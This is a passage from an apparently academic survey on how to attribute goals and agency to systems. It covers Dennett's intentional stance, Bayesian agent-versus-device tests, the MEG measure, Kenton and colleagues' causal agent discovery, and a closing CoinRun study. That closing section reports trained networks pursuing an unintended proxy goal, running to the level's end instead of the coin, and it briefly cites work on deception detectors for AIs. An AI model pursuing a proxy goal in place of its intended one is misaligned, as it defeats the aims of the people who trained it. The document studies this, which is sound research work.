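The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could predict every human movement from the motions of particles would need the intentional stance for people no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. From the Martians' point of view, then, people would seem to have no beliefs.

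Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. Countless other movements and vibrations would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have predicted the event without noticing what the alternatives have in common.

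In another of his examples, a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. A human eavesdropper can tell from her side of the conversation that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and has been asked to buy some wine. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and every use of the brakes, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

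The Martian has to recalculate the whole path whenever the conditions change, such as when a road is closed. The eavesdropper predicts the end state directly, and a closed road hardly changes it, though dinner might be late. The intentional stance is therefore worth taking when, in James's terms, the end is fixed and the means vary. The filings' end changes with the conditions, so an observer has no such short cut and might as well use physics.

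The broker example does not show that the broker would have used other means if the telephone had been dead. Dennett compares the broker's movements to spark plugs, because many kinds of plug will fit the same socket and run the engine equally well. But an engine does not replace a plug that fails. The dinner example adds what James's test checks for, since the caller would probably find another road or wine shop if one were closed. Dennett says that such patterns persist by "absorbing physical perturbations".

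The Martian can still use physics to predict the detour when someone blocks a route, but this takes more calculation. Dennett holds that observers are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

### Patterns and efficient descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of a real pattern more exact. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Consider a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, a shorter description states the rule and lists the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list of exceptions takes about 90. If the dots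 are random, no shorter description exists.

A goal can shorten a description of behaviour in the same way. The lookup table for the grid had millions of entries, but an observer could predict them all from the phrase "the shortest route to T". By Dennett's standard this pattern is real, and the mover that uses the table has a goal, even though it never plans.

His most extreme example comes from Conway's *Game of Life*, in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A suitable arrangement of around 10 trillion squares would work as a computer and could play chess. Someone could predict its next move without error by applying the rule to every square for a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognised the arrangement as a chess player could instead look for a good move and predict that. This takes far less work but can go wrong, because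 the chess program may be weak, or stray debris may drift into the machine and break it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a matching pattern in the brain. This resembles the view that a goal is an inner state. Dennett answers that selection can produce a regularity without anything representing it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but no bird contains a statement of those principles. Dennett had earlier expected some version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct for people, but he regarded it as a separate claim that needed its own evidence.

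### Do goals depend on the observer?

Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person can conflict without any deeper fact to settle which one describes her real beliefs and desires. The choice between them would then be "up to the observer", which concedes more to the observer than many realists would like. He compares this to two ways of describing noisy data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer, and both could make money by betting on what comes next. Similarly, two interpretations might agree about most of what a person wants but disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, with each right about equally often and nobody able to learn anything from the mistakes of either.

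This dependence on the observer is limited. Observers can choose between two descriptions that predict equally well, but they cannot make a bad description predict well by preferring it. Dennett compares this with astrology, where people also see elaborate patterns in human affairs but nobody has become rich by betting on them.

Ties should also become rarer as systems become more complicated. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism itself ties its goal to temperature. If an engineer adds a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device will suit hardly any other job, and it becomes much harder to describe it as pursuing anything except a warm room.

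Some recent writers think the dependence is more extensive. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer must make several arbitrary choices before attributing agency, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which variables to use in deciding where an action comes from. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

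We can accept much of this without making goals subjective. Once an observer has chosen a boundary and a model, how well the model fits is a matter of fact, just as a distance is once someone has chosen two points and a unit. Researchers could also answer several of the questions about the mouse by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with another food or by feeding the mouse first, as in a devaluation test. But no finite set of experiments can distinguish between every pair of descriptions, so some questions about exactly which goal a system has may have no answer.

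A realist can accept Dennett's method and reject his conclusion. *Can AI systems have free will* (2026) suggests that if it is useful, and perhaps indispensable, to describe a system as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it really is one. This treats predictive success as a sign of a goal, whereas Dennett thinks there is nothing more to having a goal than being predictable in this way. The two positions disagree about a system only when it is predictable as an agent but contains nothing that a realist would accept as a goal, as with the table-driven mover.

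### One detour in numbers

*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that people who warn against treating machines as human deserve a mathematical answer, with definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to be used in measurement. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already offered a way to calculate whether a goal or a rule better explains a system's behaviour. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it tries to achieve. The same system can have both descriptions. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses moves without looking ahead. Its description as a device is a huge list of numbers, while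 its description as an agent, "it wants to win", is short.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule. After an observation, the odds on one hypothesis against another equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a system on a grid keeps moving right until it reaches some food. It might have the food as its goal, or it might follow the rule "always move right". Under either hypothesis, it makes the predicted move 95 per cent of the time, and the other three directions each have a probability of 1/60. While the path is clear, both hypotheses predict the same moves. Their likelihoods are both 0.95¹⁰ after ten moves to the right, and they are still equal after a thousand.

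Now an experimenter puts a block between the system and the food, which is two squares away. The bottom edge of the grid stops the system from going under the block, so it takes the only shortest route, which is up, right, right and down.

| Move | Probability if the food is the goal | Probability if the rule is "always right" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.95 | 1/60 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
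| Down | 0.95 | 1/60 |

The two moves to the right make no difference. Each of the other two is 0.95 × 60 = 57 times as likely if the food is the goal as under the rule, so the whole detour favours the goal by 57² = 3,249 to 1. An observer who started with even odds should be 99.97 per cent confident of the goal. One who started at 1,000 to 1 against it should think it about three times as likely as the rule.

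That is strong evidence against "always right" but not against a better rule. One such rule is to move right unless blocked, and then to go up, right, right and down. This rule predicts the detour as well as the goal does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The experimenter can restore the goal's advantage by changing the shape of the obstacle. If the block is two squares wide and the food is one square further on, the shortest way is up, right, right, right, down. The rule predicts that the system will instead start down one move too early and then resume moving right. If the system takes the shortest way, the rule gets two moves wrong, and the goal again leads by 3,249 to 1.

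A sceptic can keep adding clauses to the rule. One common way to penalise this is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the clause about the detour needs 12 bits, the longer rule starts out 4,096 times less probable than the shorter one. Fitting the first detour raises its probability relative to the shorter rule by a factor of 3,249, which isn't quite enough to make up the difference. Each new shape of block may need another clause, while the description "go to the food" stays the same length, so varied obstacles are better evidence than one obstacle repeated. A rule that covered many shapes at once, such as following the edge of any block, would need fewer extra bits, and the experimenter might have to move the food to rule it out.

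### Many rules against many goals

An observer seldom has just two hypotheses in mind. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare a weighted average, or mixture, of many devices with a mixture of many agents. If *w*ᵢ is the starting weight of device *i*, and *d*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to the actions *y* after the inputs *x*, the device mixture is

*M*_d = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

They build the agent mixture *M*_g in the same way from a set of goals. With even starting odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

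*M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

They tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device's move depended on what was directly in front of it (one of six things) and its own last move (one of four). With four possible responses to each of these 24 situations, there were 4²⁴ possible rules, or nearly 300 trillion. Each agent had one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and took a shortest route to it apart from occasional errors. The observer did not know in advance how often devices or agents made errors.

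Each explanation's score, in nats, is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability of the observed moves under that explanation. A lower score is better, and a difference of *x* nats between two explanations is a likelihood ratio of *e*ˣ.

| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going directly to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
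| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling favours a device over an agent by more than 250 million to 1. Choosing all 25 moves at random would give a negative log-likelihood of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats, so a goal involving the balloons explains the circles worse than random choice does. The direct run favours an agent by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. The system that took 66 steps was still much better described as an agent, although its route was nearly twice as long as necessary.

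The direct run favoured a goal even though no route was blocked, whereas in the food example any number of unobstructed moves left the hypotheses equally likely. The results differ because the food example treated "always right" as being as likely as the goal from the start. In the direct run, that rule starts with no advantage over trillions of other rules, and the observer has to learn from the system's behaviour which response goes with which situation.

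The formulas of Orseau and colleagues imply that even a very simple, unblocked path can be evidence for a goal. If a system makes 20 identical moves along an empty corridor towards a single balloon, the device mixture gives this path a probability of 6/(21 × 22 × 23), or 1/1,771. The agent mixture gives it 1/(4 × 21), or 1/84, because there are four goals to choose from and only one error rate to learn. The path therefore favours a goal by about 21 to 1, although "keep going" is about as simple as a rule can be. Another observer could reasonably assign simple rules a higher prior probability and reach a different verdict. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on which rules the observer thought plausible beforehand.

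The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, so the test could not attribute that goal to the system that turned at walls, though one might describe it that way. In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal took 92.14 nats, while describing it as a device took 64.49, so an observer who assumed that goals never change would have called it a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description took only 30.30 nats.

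They also point out that the contrast is limited, because a planner is itself a program and a device description can include it along with its goal. If computing time is ignored, the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, no matter how many obstacles the system gets round. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which would count against a device description that includes a planner. Even then, "work out the shortest route to the food and take the first step" is still a fixed rule, so saying that a system has a goal instead of a fixed rule can only mean that the goal is the simpler way to describe it.

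### A goal for every deterministic policy

A mathematical result shows why economy matters so much. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy is deterministic, meaning it leaves nothing to chance, if and only if there is some goal and environment for which it is the only best policy. The environment is the one an observer supposes the system to believe in, which may differ from the real one, and it includes a success signal that the system cannot see. The best policy is the one most likely to achieve success at least once.

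The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) constructs an environment to suit whatever the system does. As long as the system has made the moves its policy prescribes, it has a three-quarters chance of success at each step. Once it makes a different move, it can never succeed. A system that follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after *n* steps, so it is certain to succeed in the long run. Any other policy might depart from the prescribed moves before its first success. If it has an even chance of doing so on the first move, for example, it fails with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The original policy is therefore the only optimal one.

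A random policy can never be the only best policy, because its chance of success is an average of the chances of the policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do at least as well as the average. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between left and right cannot do better than both someone who always goes left and someone who always goes right.

If the filings behave deterministically, they count as perfectly rational, because an observer need only say that they believe leaving the card would ruin everything. The lectern also counts as perfectly rational, for similar reasons. Requiring the imagined beliefs to change sensibly as new information arrives does not exclude these cases. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for one environment remains best, after each observation, for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with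 the added assumption that success has not yet occurred.

This trivialises the idea that agents are the systems whose behaviour is optimal for some goal, because every deterministic system fits that definition. More experiments would not help, because a policy already specifies what the system would do in response to every possible input. Someone who knew how Romeo and the filings would respond to any wall could still describe both as ideally rational. McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to attempts such as *Agents and Devices* to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour.

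Any policy can be made optimal by inventing an environment that punishes departures from it, but this does not trivialise a comparison that limits the goals in advance or penalises complicated ones. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals on a known grid, and circling was a poor way to reach any of them. The invented environment also has to specify the entire policy, so describing the system by that goal is no simpler than describing it by its rule. By Dennett's standard, the goal description fails for the same reason as saying that a lectern wishes to stay where it is. Romeo differs from the filings because we can use a short description, "he wants to reach Juliet", to predict what he would do about many different walls. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework does not yet determine which attributions are better than others, and they suspect that the answer depends on limits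 on what real systems can remember and compute.

Such limits can change the theorem itself. Their example is a driver with no memory who has to take the second exit from a motorway where all the exits look alike. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off stays on the motorway. A driver who continues at each exit with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one quarter when *p* is one half. The single best policy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit.

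The theorem depends on letting the observer choose the system's beliefs and its goal together. Behaviour constrains only the combination of the two, since someone who walks past a café may not want coffee or may think the café is closed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what most animals want, so researchers can use an animal's actions to work out what it believes, but that with language models they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals.

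## Formal measures: what a system does against what it would do

An observer who can choose which beliefs and goal to attribute to a system can make almost any behaviour look rational. A causal model limits that freedom by specifying in advance which variables matter and how they affect each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to score how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses one to test whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, and both papers start from Dennett's ideas, but their definitions give different results for a mouse with a single habit.

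### A mouse on ice

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse has to choose without knowing where the cheese is this time.

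If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Going left works the other 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a mouse goes right on every trial. It may be after the cheese, or it may go right regardless of the cheese.

### Scoring what the mouse does

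MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They begin with a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Then they work out how a system with that utility function would behave at every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the system.

For a single choice, these model policies pick option *d* with a probability proportional to exp(*βu*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures competence. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese 0, the model mouse goes right with probability

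1 / (1 + exp(−0.4*β*)),

because the two options differ by 0.4. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, at *β* = 5 it goes right 88 per cent of the time, and as *β* grows without limit it always goes right.

The score of a policy *π* for a utility function *U* is

MEG_*U*(*π*) = max E_*π*[ Σ ( ln *m*(*D* | *I*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *D* is a decision, *I* is the information the system has when it makes that decision, *n* is the number of options, and *m* is one of the model policies. The sum covers all the decisions, E_*π* averages over what the system actually does, and "max" means we use whichever model policy best predicts that behaviour.

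A mouse that goes right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that goes left or right with equal probability scores 0. For a mouse that always goes right, the perfectly competent model predicts every move with certainty, so the score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues prove in general that a policy gets the highest possible score if it is the only optimal policy.

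A score of ln 2 means the observed choice is twice as probable if the mouse pursues the goal as if it chooses at random. The score compares the goal only with random choice, whereas the method of Orseau, McGill and Legg would have included "always go right" as a rival explanation.

Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70. The mouse that always goes right is making the worst possible choice, but it still scores ln 2, because a model with a large negative *β* predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that such consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. Moving the cheese would then change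 the mouse's score from ln 2 to −ln 2, but we could not have predicted that change from the first score.

The measure works better when the situation varies during observation. In the paper's own version of the example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can tell where it is, and there is no ice. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time. It scores 0 because no model beats random choice at predicting it, while a mouse that follows the cheese scores ln 2. The measure can therefore distinguish the two mice, but only in circumstances that make them behave differently.

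### Hard goals and easy ones

Factors other than an obstacle can also make success informative. MacDermott and colleagues calculated scores for optimal policies on a windy 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to get past a cliff. They varied how many squares counted as the goal. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour.

| Goal squares | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
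|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The agent behaved optimally every time, but its score for the stated goal roughly halved once there was more than one square to aim for. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The best-fitting goal kept a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. In the first row, the fitted goal should have scored at least as high as the stated one, but the search can miss the best fit, so its results are only lower bounds.

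On this definition, default behaviour can be strong evidence of a goal if few policies would reach that goal by chance. The mouse's single choice is weak evidence because half of all possible habits would have taken it to the right.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To make this precise, they pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location *q*, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

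An experimenter can change a mechanism before or after the mouse settles on its rule. In a pre-policy intervention, the experimenter changes the ice on every trial, lets the mouse learn, and then records what it does. In a post-policy intervention, the experimenter changes the ice without warning on a single later trial. The mouse has no chance to adapt to that change, so only pre-policy interventions can reveal adaptation. Similarly, Romeo can plan around a wall he sees before he sets out, but not around a trapdoor that opens under his feet. Devaluing a rat's food is a pre-policy intervention because the rat learns that the food is bad before the test begins.

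To find the agents in a system, Kenton and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Take two variables and hold all the others fixed, mechanisms included. Change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, such as from *q* to the decision rule, stop the variable at the start of the arrow from affecting anything further along. If the response continues, the system cares about that variable for its own sake.
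3. Restore those effects, and stop the responding variable from affecting anything. If the response now ceases, the system was responding because of what its actions would bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable it points to as a decision and the variable it comes from as a utility. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

A mouse that wants cheese and learns from experience should behave like this:

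| Goes where it intends (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The mouse's rule responds to both *p* and *q*, so step 1 gives an arrow from each. The arrow from *q* passes both checks, because getting the cheese has no further effects to remove and the mouse stops responding to *q* if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from *p* fails in step 2, because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice if its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, and treats position as only a means.

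The MEG score cannot separate means from ends in this way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a goal only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. If the cheese is usually on the right, for example, the mouse scores at least as high for being on the right as for eating the cheese.

The mouse that always goes right makes the same choice in all four rows. No arrow points into its decision rule, so it is not an agent, although it had the top MEG score when the cheese was usually on the right.

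The change has to be large enough to alter what an ideal mouse would do. If *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58 per cent of the time and an ideal mouse would carry on as before, so an experimenter who tried only that change would learn nothing from the mouse's persistence.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct answer under strong assumptions. Every agent has to find the best rule after each change, and must not switch arbitrarily between equally good rules. The experimenter also has to be able to change each mechanism in any way the test requires. Real animals adapt more slowly and behave less consistently than the proof assumes. For example, a mouse that needed a thousand trials to notice the new ice would fail a hundred-trial test.

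What a system does by default can show how goal-directed it is under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, but it is never enough to establish agency under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the system would do if things were different. The adaptable mouse is still an agent if nobody ever moves the cheese, so the experimenter's intervention does not create the agent.

### Thermostats and their makers

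Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat, the standard example of a simple goal-directed device, is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder.

This judgment holds even though the thermostat copes with cold nights and open windows. Those disturbances change the temperature it measures, and its rule already covers every temperature. Altering the heater changes what the thermostat's own action does, which its rule doesn't cover. On the MEG measure, by contrast, the thermostat scores ln 2 for each on-off decision that has a single best answer. Without the sign correction, it would score just as high if it were freezing the room.

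If the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so they count the system that includes training as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once it has stopped learning. They stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

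In the comments on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, since it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted both with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again. On this view, Pflüger and Huxley could both be partly right about the headless frog, because the wiping has a purpose that comes from the frog's evolutionary history.

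However, inherited agency depends on an object's past as well as on what it can do. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. But if a plumber had picked out an identical rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent by the same reasoning. This explains why we say the plumber's rock is there to stop the water, but it does not help us predict what the rock will do when the pipe changes, unless the plumber is still around.

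The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Each description is reasonable, which shows that someone must choose the variables before the procedure can find an agent. Unlike Flint's definition of an optimizing system, though, the procedure identifies which part of the chosen system makes the decisions.

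### Should a frozen policy that replans count?

Some policies stop learning but can still make new plans. For example, a robot mouse whose program never changes could read the current values of *p* and *q* from a notice at the start of each trial and work out which way to go. It would make the right choice in all four rows of the table.

Whether this robot counts as an agent depends on what we include in the model. If we leave out the notice, changing the cheese's usual location changes the robot's settled choice, so the procedure identifies an agent. If we include the notice as something the robot observes, its rule for responding to notices never changes, so the procedure finds no agent.

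MacDermott and colleagues make a similar criticism. Their mouse and the one on the ice have essentially the same causal structure, but the procedure finds an agent only in the model with mechanism variables, and the definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. Everitt replied on the forum that repeated trials provide a natural way to separate them, since a mechanism is whatever the system can adapt to from one trial to the next. That helps with an animal that learns slowly, but it doesn't settle the case of the robot, because both models describe the same repeated trials. In a critique on the LessWrong page *discovering agents*, Roman Leventov calls it "dangerously ignorant" to assume that policies stay fixed within a single interaction. A system that can reflect and plan may change its policy after one event.

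There is a good case for counting the robot as an agent. A person described in enough detail also has a fixed rule, like the response function Newell described, so anyone who excludes the robot because its program is fixed would have to exclude the person too. What matters for prediction is that the robot changes course when its actions have new effects, and it does so faster than a mouse that has to learn by slipping.

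The objection is that a robot with a lookup table of four answers, one for each row, would behave identically. To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter would have to try other values of *p* and *q*, or add a fourth square. Even then, success would show only that the robot adapts to those kinds of change. If the notice were wrong, the robot would keep going the wrong way.

It therefore seems better to say what a system adapts to, and how quickly, than to give a yes-or-no answer. In *agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and which changes to its environment or goal it can cope with. They note that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. They rank language models as highly adaptable because they can learn new things from a prompt,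 although reading it does not change their trained weights. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) similarly makes the system's boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon part of an experiment's specification. If the horizon is one trial, the robot counts as adapting but the slow-learning mouse does not.

### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that MEG fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy there is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. Strategy also makes no difference for a stone that cannot move, or for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every system goal-directed towards whatever it cannot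 influence.

The formula addresses this, because if every policy leads to the same expected utility, the only model policy is random choice and any behaviour scores exactly 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof, but object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right, but only in the sense that none of the behaviours provides evidence of the goal, which is what a score of 0 means.

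A bigger problem is that a hungry mouse searching every corner of the empty maze also scores 0 for finding cheese, although it is plainly looking for some, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent. Kenton and colleagues' approach handles this case better, because the experimenter can put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes depending on where the cheese is.

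Another way to separate goals from abilities is to measure how much of its ability a system uses. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. If we treat slipping as a limit on what the mouse on the ice can do, its best possible success rate is 0.70 and the random rate is 0.50. The mouse that always goes right achieves 0.70 and scores 1, even though it misses the cheese 30 per cent of the time. After the cheese moves, it scores (0.30 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = −1. This method needs a separate estimate of the system's capabilities, and the score can exceed 1 if that estimate is too low.

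### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection. They see no general way to tell which version of a goal a system has, since anyone can turn one goal into another by adding a condition. A tennis player who wins, for example, may have wanted to win, or to win in under two hours. The same objection underlies their question about which cheese the mouse wants.

We can sometimes tell from a system's behaviour whether its goal is broad or narrow. On the windy grid with four goal squares, the stated goal scored 18.9 and the best-fitting one 35.4, because the agent kept heading for only some of the squares. If two versions of a goal have predicted the same behaviour so far, we need a new situation to distinguish them, such as a tennis match that lasts more than two hours.

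Researchers also can't avoid the problem by allowing every possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the top score if its goal can be to perform exactly the actions it performs, a result similar to McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic policies. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by scoring the policy on outcomes and leaving out its own actions. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. But leaving out too much may make the score misleadingly low, because the real goal may be something nobody thought to measure.

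A further objection, from Rajcic and Søgaard, is that MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that does not react. But if two mice are competing for one piece of cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the methods available for several agents soon need too much computation. Kenton and colleagues do allow for several agents, as long as each one responds optimally to the others, but their procedure merges agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot want the same outcome, it labels all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

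Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle these questions. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only put data points into categories and never acted. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

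Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what goals those systems have. They are still open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For both definitions, the most important assumptions are which alternatives a system has, which changes it could have detected, and whether the process that made the system counts as part of it. These assumptions explain most of the differences between the verdicts below.

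| System | MEG score | Agent by itself, on the adaptation test? | Agent together with what made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock that blocks a pipe | 0 if the model gives it only one possible size. The maximum if the model lists other sizes and only this one blocks the pipe. | No. It stays the same if the pipe gets wider. | No if it rolled there by chance. Yes if a plumber chose it to fit. |
| A thermostat | High for keeping the room near the set point. | No. It uses the same rule when the heater starts to cool. | Yes. Its designers would have built it differently. |
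| A frozen policy | High if the goal predicts its behaviour in the situations observed. | Usually no. Arguably yes if it replans when its actions have new effects. | Yes. Training would have produced a different policy. |
| A human | High for some goals and low for others. | Yes, if the person learns of the change. | Yes, but the person already qualifies alone. |

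## Attributing goals to artificial agents

Engineers who train a program by trial and error choose what to reward, but the program's goal may be something else. Training favours any behaviour that works in the training situations, and several goals can produce the same behaviour there. For example, if the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right may or may not be after the cheese. To find out which goal a trained program has, if it has one, researchers can change its situation or look inside it.

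### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only touching the coin earned a reward, and the networks learned to do it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

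A network that ignores the coin will still touch it quite often, because the coin is often in its way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

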